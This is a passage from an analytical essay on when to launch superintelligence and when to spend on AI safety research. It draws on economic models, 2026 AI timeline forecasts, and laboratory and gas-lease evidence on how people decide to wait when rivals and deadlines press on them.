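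The developer may also be able to change the rival's behaviour. Starting from the second row, halving the rival's hazard rate raises the best achievable chance from 61 to 65 percent, and making the rival as safe as the developer raises it to 69 percent. On these numbers, sharing safety research helps more than slowing the rival by half. The calculation holds k fixed, although k depends on how much developers spend on safety research and when.

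### Whether the delay renews itself

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that its reasoning would justify delaying launch forever. If the average living person always has 40 years left, the reader reasoned, a calculation that favours a three-year delay today should favour another three-year delay next year.

This doesn't follow when safety research is making progress, because the risk level at which it is best to launch stays the same while the risk falls towards it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the best wait is 8.4 years.

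Bostrom thinks people could postpone a launch indefinitely for other reasons. They often give far more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones, so they might put off the launch when the planned date arrives, and do so again on every later date. The same could happen if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait. Competition shortens the time available for safety research, but he expects it to prevent indefinite postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

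### If people stop dying for other reasons

In Bostrom's models, the harm from waiting is mostly that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime, so better medicine would make waiting less harmful. If mortality fell to 1/1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent, and from 2.2 to 7.4 years at 80 percent. With a lower discount rate, the pause at 80 percent would be 22 years. Bostrom says that even before such a medical breakthrough, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years.

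A critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine or in cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would make it best to wait longer. But he said that longevity research has been slow and that very few people choose cryonics. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible. He did not answer the objection with an estimate, and his main tables in effect set the chance of a breakthrough arriving in time at zero.

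Lower mortality lengthens the best wait much less when there is a dangerous rival. In the example with k = 0.25, cutting mortality to 1/1,400 lengthens the best wait from 6.8 to 20.7 years without a rival, but only from 2.6 to 3.2 years with a rival at h = 0.2 and a constant risk of 50 percent.

### People who don't exist yet

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's stated limits a kind of deniability clause and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one. He adds that most people would refuse a large chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should launch without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader of the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations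 should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't claim the person-affecting standpoint is correct, only that it may be one part of a reasonable view and is worth working out separately. On consent, he said the trade-offs can be analysed without settling who should decide, just as a surgeon can explain the odds to a patient who makes the final choice. These replies justify the calculations better than the slogan about harbours, which he offers as a practical conclusion even though it depends on whose interests count.

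Even a small concern for future people greatly changes the calculated dates. One reader assumed that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations. The wait then rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch drops from 19 to about 6 percent. Existing people therefore lose relatively little from a ten-year delay, even when the calculated optimum is almost immediate.

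Binder's 2021 model of deployment risk, which Bostrom cites, uses a fully impersonal valuation and maximises the chance that humanity survives to launch a safe superintelligence. Ordinary deaths don't count in it, because other people take the place of those who die. The danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of such an extinction. This is the formula above without a rival, with m as the yearly extinction risk. If m is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk is about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent in Bostrom's model. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, the wait is 38 years instead of 9.4.

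In Binder's model, shared safety research could also backfire. A government that believes it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9 percent. If a published technique cut that risk from 12 to 5 percent, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. In the example with a rival, sharing safety work would still be worthwhile unless it raised the rival's hazard rate from 0.2 to about 0.68 or more.

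Impersonal models don't always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can switch on an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner chooses how long to leave it on, and growth stops when it is switched off (Houlden, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, 2024). Suppose growth is 10 percent a year, the risk is 1 percent a year, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner should run it for about four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Bostrom notes that the planner should tolerate much more risk if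 the AI also reduces mortality.

The choice of standpoint matters most when no rival can launch. With k = 0.25 and a starting risk of 50 percent, replacing ordinary mortality with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction lengthens the best wait from 6.8 to 19.3 years if there is no rival or if the rival is always equally safe. If the rival's risk stays at 50 percent and h is 0.2, the wait grows only from 2.6 to 3.2 years. A developer that expects a reckless rival would therefore choose nearly the same date from either standpoint, and has far more to gain from making the rival safer or slower.

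## When to spend on safety research if AI may arrive soon

The launch dates in Bostrom's models depend on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which depends partly on when funders pay for it. A funder who saves can invest the money and buy more research later. But research is useless if it comes too late for the AI it was meant to make safe, so the option to spend later expires when powerful AI arrives.

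A rough rule compares the two effects. Suppose a dollar buys the same amount of research in any year, savings grow at a yearly rate g, and s is the chance that AI doesn't arrive within the year. A dollar spent now buys one unit of research. A dollar saved for a year buys 1 + g units, but they are useful only with probability s. Saving is better when

*s(1 + g) > 1.*

If savings grow by 8.5 percent a year, roughly the historical return on shares in large American companies, the funder should save only if the chance of AI arriving within the year is below 8 percent. If savings grow by 20 percent, the cutoff is 17 percent.

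### A spending schedule from 2022

In practice, doubling a budget doesn't double the research, and prices change. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models both effects for a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is the funder's control over how developers build AI, through personal connections or policy.

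With their best guesses, yearly spending of x changes the stock of research R at the rate

*x^0.3 − 0.03R.*

The exponent means doubling a year's spending adds only 23 percent to that year's new research. Spreading a fixed budget over two years instead of one therefore buys 62 percent more research. A funder who spends almost nothing this year can't cheaply make up for it later, however well their investments do.

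Influence is harder to store. Half of it disappears in about 2.8 years, and new influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

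*1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),*

where S₀ is the level that gives an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises around it. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness achieves little at first, a lot in the middle and little again near the top. The funder picks the schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates and discounted by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes.

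The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. Where the table shows a range, Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same case.

| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
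| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

When safety is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder saves so that it can later afford the level of spending at which extra money helps most. If AGI is only eight years away, the funder has no time to save and spends faster than in any other case. Timing also matters much less when AGI is far off. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improves the result by 39 percent in the medium case with arrival around 2030, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with arrival around 2050.

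The 35 percent figure applies to one set of assumptions. When Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. Even these rates were higher than what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer estimated at 3 percent at most.

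They also consider a late warning, after which the funder knows that AGI is close. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money in the last six months gives 36 percent more utility than having no warning, and being able to spend 20 percent in the last year gives 56 percent more. The prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending before it, apparently because having researchers and results by then helps more than having cash. Under their inputs, doubling the money spent on research after the warning adds only about 4 percent to what that research produces, while doubling the stock of research beforehand adds 23 percent.

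For a funder who expects AI to arrive early, saving for a late arrival was only occasionally the best plan. In the case described, success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and the discount rate is low. Influence must also either stay affordable or not matter much. Conversely, a funder who expects a late arrival should sometimes spend quickly, if research can't replace influence and influence is about to become expensive.

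### Why another model never spends more than 5 percent

The model in Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower spending rates. Its funder decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years. Even if the median is a decade away, the funder spends only 5 percent a year during that decade.

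The difference comes mainly from how the models value money left over when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer give it no value. Dickens values it at the logarithm of the remaining capital if AGI is safe, and at zero if everyone dies. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave leftover money no value, and the funder then spent far more, in some conditions the whole budget.

The best amount to spend on safety depends on how much survival is worth apart from the money left over. Suppose a funder who spends a fraction x of a fortune has a chance √x of preventing a disaster. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend everything. If survival is worth only what the leftover money can buy, the funder maximises √x(1 − x) and spends a third. If survival also has its own value, equal to V times what the whole fortune could buy afterwards, the best fraction is (V + 1)/3, so the funder should spend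 everything once V reaches 2.

For a disaster that would kill everyone, V is surely far above 2, since nearly all of what people would lose has nothing to do with one philanthropist's savings, so Cook and Corlouer's assumption is closer to the truth. Dickens worried that a model with no other use for money would automatically make heavy spending look best. That is a fair concern for a donor who also wants to fund other causes, but it is a reason to compare AI safety with those causes, not to value humanity's survival by the donor's savings.

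The inputs to both models are now out of date. Dickens took a median arrival date of about 2050 from surveys, and Cook cited a 2040 median from the forecasting site Metaculus. The shortest case in Cook and Corlouer's main results gave the funder eight years, and their distribution of arrival dates put very little weight on the first few years. Their estimate of the money available included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. AI also does little of the research in either model.

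### How soon AI may arrive, as seen in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly estimates when AI will reach various milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full ranges, assuming that companies go as fast as they can. The table adds the philosopher Toby Ord's forecast from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay written earlier in 2026. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

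| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |

In November, METR's evaluators published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded by sharply shortening their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance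 that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

The evidence behind this revision is limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

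In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. He also thinks that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers about what they would give up imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

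Other forecasters disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below one half. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel surveyed in April and May gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost.

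Recent experience is a reason to give less weight to the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. The AI Futures Project also overestimated the pace of progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be 70 to 90 percent as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario.

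The disagreement is less of an obstacle for a funder than it looks. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, or about 4 percent a year. By the rough rule, a funder who fully accepted this forecast and earned 8.5 percent a year should save the next dollar. If the chance of arrival in the coming year were 50 percent, the middle of the November range, the funder should clearly spend it. A funder who gave the faster forecast more than about 8 percent credence, and Ord's the rest, should spend the dollar now rather than hold it for a year. With equal credence in both forecasts, and a constant yearly chance under each, saving would come out ahead only after about 19 years, the sort of horizon on which patient philanthropy relies.

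### Which arrival date to plan for

Which AI arrival date to prepare for depends on both how likely each date is and how much the same effort might achieve in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second factor leverage, and compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work to prevent AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.

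The paper gives two sets of rough estimates of how much the future is worth if AI doesn't take over. The future is worth 29 or 54 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It is also worth 58 or 93 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because China is more likely to lead by 2045 and, in the paper's view, outcomes would be worse if it does. According to the paper, repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put the 2027 case first.

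On these estimates, people should focus on the 2027 case if they could reduce the risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Investments in AI companies may make funders richest when they have the least time to spend the money. For work that would improve the future if AI doesn't take over, the paper tentatively favours planning for 2045.

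A funder still has to multiply leverage by the probability of each case. Suppose a funder could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case. On the paper's estimates of value, the 2027 case would deserve priority if it were about three times as likely as the 2035 case. The paper appeared in January, ten months before the METR report. A funder who accepts the November forecasts could well think the 2027 case is that much more likely, while one who accepts Ord's forecast would not.

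Ord argues for a broad spread of projects. He wants governments and academics to do much more to prepare for an early arrival of AI, but suspects that AI safety specialists already focus too much on that possibility. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it keeps 80 percent of the value it would have had with no deadline. He guesses that if someone's best project before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years, it will still be their best about half the time after considering them. But if the chance of arrival before 2028 is 35 to 65 percent, even a project that has its effect at the end of 2027 loses that share of its value.

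One commenter on the essay agreed with considering a broad range of dates, but thought most people should focus on early ones. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He argued that fewer people are working on the problem now, that the risks are greater if AI comes soon, and that it is easier to design measures for a world that resembles the present one. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

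That last claim matters most to a funder. If it is true, wrongly expecting AI to arrive early is a safer mistake than wrongly expecting it to arrive late. The claim seems right for tests and security measures that developers can use at once, and Forethought agrees that a research community built for early arrival could later turn to other problems. It is less convincing for starting a research field in China or supporting politicians early in their careers, because more short-term work can't make up for the years lost by starting late.

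Another commenter objected that too few people were working to delay AI. Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder can't affect the arrival date, so they leave out delaying AI as a way to keep the option open.

Waiting until the arrival date is clear is a poor alternative. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will be possible. The METR report shows that useful evidence can arrive earlier, but if the November forecasts are correct, that evidence came only about a year before the deadline. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

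### When later research would be more productive

A funder may also want to wait because researchers will have better tools and more relevant systems to study. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once the system exists, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has said that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. Under the rough rule, if AI tools double the research a dollar buys next year and savings grow by 8.5 percent, saving is better as long as s is above 0.46. Even a 50 percent chance of AI arriving within the year would then not justify spending everything now.

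But the same progress that improves the tools also brings the deadline closer. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, firms face a related choice between deploying AI now, waiting, and running a pilot to prepare for later models. A firm that deploys now can capture only part of later improvements without paying for a new system. In one example, that share is 20 percent. The expected capability of next year's models then rises from 1.8 to 2.4 times today's level:

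| Choice | Value if next year's models are 1.8 times as capable | Value if they are 2.4 times as capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Run a pilot | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it adds more value to waiting than to immediate deployment, and the most to the pilot. If immediate deployment captured 90 percent of the improvement, it would be worth 0.95 in the second case and would be the best choice.

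These numbers are illustrative, and competition enters the model only as a fixed cost of delay. For safety research, the corresponding share is the portion of today's work that would still apply to later systems. Cook guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. A good method for testing any model could remain useful after a detailed study of one model's peculiarities is obsolete.

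To model expiry, we can assume the later opportunity survives with probability s. The pilot costs 0.12, so it beats waiting if s is above 0.54 in the slower case and above 0.17 in the faster one. If faster progress halved s from 0.6 to 0.3, the pilot would still be the best choice and worth more than before. A funder in a similar position should pay now for people, equipment and methods that will make later research better, and put off large projects that depend on the details of today's models.

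### Research that takes years and research that AI could do quickly

Some research has to be done in sequence, so extra money can't speed it up much. A doctoral student needs years of training, and a new field has to develop shared methods before many people can work in it. Other research consists of many separate tasks, such as running thousands of tests on a finished model. A funder could pay for these tasks all at once or leave them to AI.

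Cook and Corlouer test a different meaning of "serial", in which each discovery makes the next one more expensive because only a few people can solve the remaining problems. They find that the funder should spend faster when research is highly serial or highly parallel than when it is in between, but they have no explanation for the serial result. Their model doesn't give individual projects a minimum duration, the factor that matters most when the deadline is near.

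For example, suppose a project takes people four years, and that from two years on AI will be able to do some of the steps ten times as fast. Assume that researchers can do the steps in any order, one at a time:

| Work that AI can't speed up | Finished if people do everything | Finished if the project starts after two years | Finished if it starts now with the slow steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
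| 1 year | 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 years | 4 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |

When AI can speed up most of the project, starting late with AI is quicker than relying on people throughout. Starting now on the steps that AI can't do quickly is quicker still. Early work on the other steps saves little time, since AI will later do two years of that work in about ten weeks.

Training people is one of the slow steps. In a reply to a reader, Dickens modelled a field that has 1 percent of the labour it needs and could grow by 20 percent a year if everyone worked on recruitment and training. With AGI expected around 2050, everyone in his model would do that until 2050 and only then start direct research. Thirty years of this growth would multiply the workforce more than 200 times, but one year would add only 20 percent, so the model gives little support to recruitment if AI is likely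 to arrive in 2027.

Leaving the rest to AI requires a period when AI is good enough to do the research but not yet beyond human control. Forethought expects this period to last longer if AI arrives later, and thinks funders could then use many AI systems as researchers without the delays of recruiting people. It expects little time for this in its 2027 case. If the period lasted six months, a project with a year of steps that AI can't speed up would finish too late unless it had started beforehand.

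It is also unclear which research AI will be able to take over. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the question of whether a system is safe often has no clear answer. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so any safety research it does might not be trustworthy. Even if AI labour becomes very cheap, people therefore need to develop ways of checking that research before they rely on it.

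## Laboratory and market evidence on waiting under rivals and deadlines

The funders and developers in these models wait for exactly the optimal time. Real people may stop waiting too soon or wait too long, and the fear of losing an option may influence them too much or too little. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can calculate the optimal wait, and in Louisiana gas fields, where firms lose their drilling rights on a fixed date.

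### Learning to wait without rivals

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) gave people an investment whose value moved randomly with an upward trend. A player could invest at any moment and collect the current value minus a fixed cost, but the opportunity could vanish without warning. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the best policy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin. The working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that 69 players had 80 attempts each.

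When the best margin was small, players invested at close to the right value. When it was larger, they invested too early at first but came close to the right value by their last 20 attempts. They responded too weakly to differences in volatility and the hazard rate of expiry.

In one version of the experiment, the investment's value started at the player's cost, and the best policy was to wait until it reached 1.5 times the cost. The value reaches that level before the opportunity expires only about 30 percent of the time. A player who invested at 1.25 times the cost would succeed about half the time, but would earn half as much on each success and 14 percent less on average. Because the best policy misses about 70 percent of opportunities, an expired option isn't in itself evidence that its holder waited too long. Yet on average, players reacted more strongly to missed opportunities than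 to gains they had lost by investing early.

The participants learned to wait because they could try again 80 times and see what the value did after they had invested. An AI developer makes few comparable decisions, and one that releases a model early never sees how the same release would have gone a year later. Experience also doesn't correct everyone's mistakes. In *Rational and Heuristic Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market* (2016), traders chose how much to learn before they traded, and about 40 percent relied on a simple rule of thumb that experience didn't eliminate.

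### Adding two rivals

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) used almost the same task with 72 students, who played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three. In the groups, whoever invested first took the opportunity and the others got nothing. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80, and nobody learned whether a rival had invested until the round was over. The opportunity could still expire at random, after 29 seconds on average for half the students and 67 seconds for the rest.

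| | Opportunity lasts 29 seconds on average | Opportunity lasts 67 seconds on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best value at which to invest alone, if cost is 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Equilibrium value with two rivals, if cost is 50 | 60 at most | 60 at most |
| Median value at which players invested alone | about 80 | about 87 |
| Median value at which players invested with two rivals | 66 or 67 | 66 or 67 |

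The medians cover players with all costs, so they aren't directly comparable with the rows above them. Most players again invested too early when alone. With rivals, they invested much earlier still, at values close to those the theory predicts. In the published version, Anderson and colleagues (2010) conclude that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest.

Players without rivals waited for a higher value when the opportunity was likely to last longer. In groups, the opportunity's average lifetime made no detectable difference, as the theory predicts, because a rival would probably take the opportunity long before it expired by chance. If AI developers behave the same way, removing another threat to their ability to wait, such as a closing governance window, will hardly slow them down while they still fear that a rival will act first.

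Practice also had the opposite effect once there were rivals, leading the students to invest sooner. At first they demanded a profit of about 7 or 8 points before investing. The fitted trend implies that by the 25th round they demanded about 4 points in one version and 3 in the other. The best fixed demand against the rivals they faced was 7.5 points, so they ended up investing too early, though their earnings stayed close to the theoretical level. The feedback may have contributed, since in most rounds at least two players in each group learned that they had won nothing.

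The player with the lowest cost invested first about 80 percent of the time. Economists would call that efficient, because the opportunity goes to whoever can use it most cheaply. But if safety testing is one of the costs of launching an AI model, the developer with the lowest cost may be the one that tests least.

Two features of the game made restraint harder than it might be among AI companies. Anderson and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round, so players couldn't build trust or punish a rival later. They also gave nothing to the player who invested second, which rules out the joint delay in Weeds's model. But hurrying was less risky than in an AI race, because players couldn't invest when the value was below their own cost. Investing early could therefore reduce their profit but never cause a loss.

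### Races that cost more than the prize

Rivals can lose money in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their own bid and only the highest bidder wins. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran one with 1,395 participants, who each competed one-on-one against another person or an AI for 30 rounds, with a prize of 100 points per round. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the rival has bid 100. The player would lose 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by raising the bid to 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice, so bidding can continue past the point where anyone can profit.

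Most pairs stopped well before that. The median pair's average closing price was 50, and prices fell over the 30 rounds, but 14 percent of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth. Nobody gained information by holding back, so the experiment doesn't test waiting. It does show that some people will stay in a race at a loss rather than write off what they have already spent, and AI developers have spent a great deal.

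Ferraz and Houf also varied the opponent's description separately from the actual opponent, without telling anyone anything false. For the same opponent, hearing that it was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points. Hearing that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points, while the plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect. A government or company may therefore adjust how hard it races depending on how people describe its rival, even if the rival's behavior doesn't change.

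### Drilling before the lease runs out

In the Haynesville Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in Louisiana, firms lease drilling rights from landowners and lose them if they haven't started a well by a fixed date. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies 38,694 of these leases across 1,226 units of land, each about a square mile. Most leases ran for three years, and more than three quarters let the firm pay for an extension, nearly always of two years. One producing well keeps all the current leases in its unit in force for as long as it produces, and the firm can then drill more wells there at any time.

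Drilling rose sharply in the months before the first lease in a unit expired, and again two years later when extensions ran out. It also peaked about two years after the price of gas did. The rush before expiry occurred whether or not the firm controlled neighbouring units, so fear of neighbouring firms doesn't seem to explain it. The rush was also stronger where more of the unit's other leases were about to lapse, so firms seem to have responded to how much they stood to lose as well as to the date.

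Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated the cost of the rush by fitting a model of firms' decisions to 241 units, of which firms had drilled 73. The first well in a unit earned an average of $1.18 million when no leases were about to expire, and $0.24 million when leases on more than a tenth of the land were about to expire. In the latter case, 37 percent of first wells lost money.

A firm could still have a good reason to drill at a loss, because one well preserved the right to drill others. In the terms used for clueless agents, the firm was paying to prolong an option. Years later, most firms hadn't used that option, and about three quarters of the drilled units still had only one well. Firms that could buy more time through an extension often did so instead of drilling at once. Where the first lease to expire had an extension clause, the rush to drill before the original deadline was smaller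 and the rush two years later was larger.

An AI developer might similarly release an unprofitable model to keep its place among the leaders. But a producing well holds the land for decades, while a developer has to keep releasing better models. A driller can also watch the market until the last few months before deciding, but a developer can't, because it doesn't know when a rival will launch.

Herrnstadt and colleagues also simulated outcomes under other lease terms. The table gives their results for a unit of average productivity. Surplus is the combined gain to the firm and the landowner after tax, and a royalty is the landowner's share of the revenue.

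| Lease terms | Chance of drilling within five years | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No royalty, no deadline | 30% | $2.60 million |
| No royalty, five-year deadline | 90% | $2.14 million |
| 25% royalty, no deadline | 8% | $1.71 million |
| 25% royalty, five-year deadline | 25% | $1.76 million |

Without a royalty, the deadline triples the chance of drilling and destroys 18 percent of the surplus, because firms drill before prices justify it. With a royalty, the deadline slightly increases the surplus, because a firm that pays the whole cost of a well but keeps only three quarters of the revenue would otherwise wait too long. Averaged over units of all productivities, the deadline recovers about 7 percent of the surplus that the royalty destroys. It recovers 43 percent in a simulation of older-style gas fields, where each lease has room for one well and firms don't choose how much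 water to pump in.

So a deadline can improve timing when something else is making people too slow. AI developers bear only part of the harm from a premature release, which tends to make them too fast, and a deadline would then make their timing worse. They also collect only part of the benefits, which could make them too slow. The drilling data can't show which effect is larger for AI, and even for gas, the surplus counts only effects on the firm and the landowner.

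### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two were tied.

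A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who chose it in half the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

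The rules of the game may explain the first of these results. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same gets half the prize, or 50 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins all 100, with a setback risk of 10 percent in the 90 percent group and 7 percent in the 60 percent group. The incentive to choose Unsafe once was almost the same in both groups, so the result doesn't show that people ignore danger when they race.

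After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the two companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect wasn't statistically significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates imply that being further ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns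 don't establish cause and effect.

Copying makes the opening move important. In the analysis of four simple strategies, starting Safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90 percent. At 10 or 60 percent, players start with Unsafe in equilibrium, and two players who copy each other then never return to Safe. These players saw every move their rival made, but real developers often can't see what a competitor is training, so they may copy what they imagine it is doing.

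The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster, since a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Adding one might make people hold back, though in the model by Abraham and colleagues, each side holds back only if it expects the other to hold back too. Researchers could test this by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and varying how much each knows about the other's choices.

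## What AI developers have done when waiting meant falling behind

An AI developer that waits risks losing customers, staff and its place among the leaders, while a volunteer who played Safe in Fernández Domingos and Han's race risked only a few points. Anthropic wrote down in 2023 what it would do if safety required it to stop, and its later changes to that promise are the best-documented case of a developer deciding whether it could accept the losses from waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI also halted parts of their training several times in 2026, which gives a little evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing briefly.

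### A pledge to pause, and its exception

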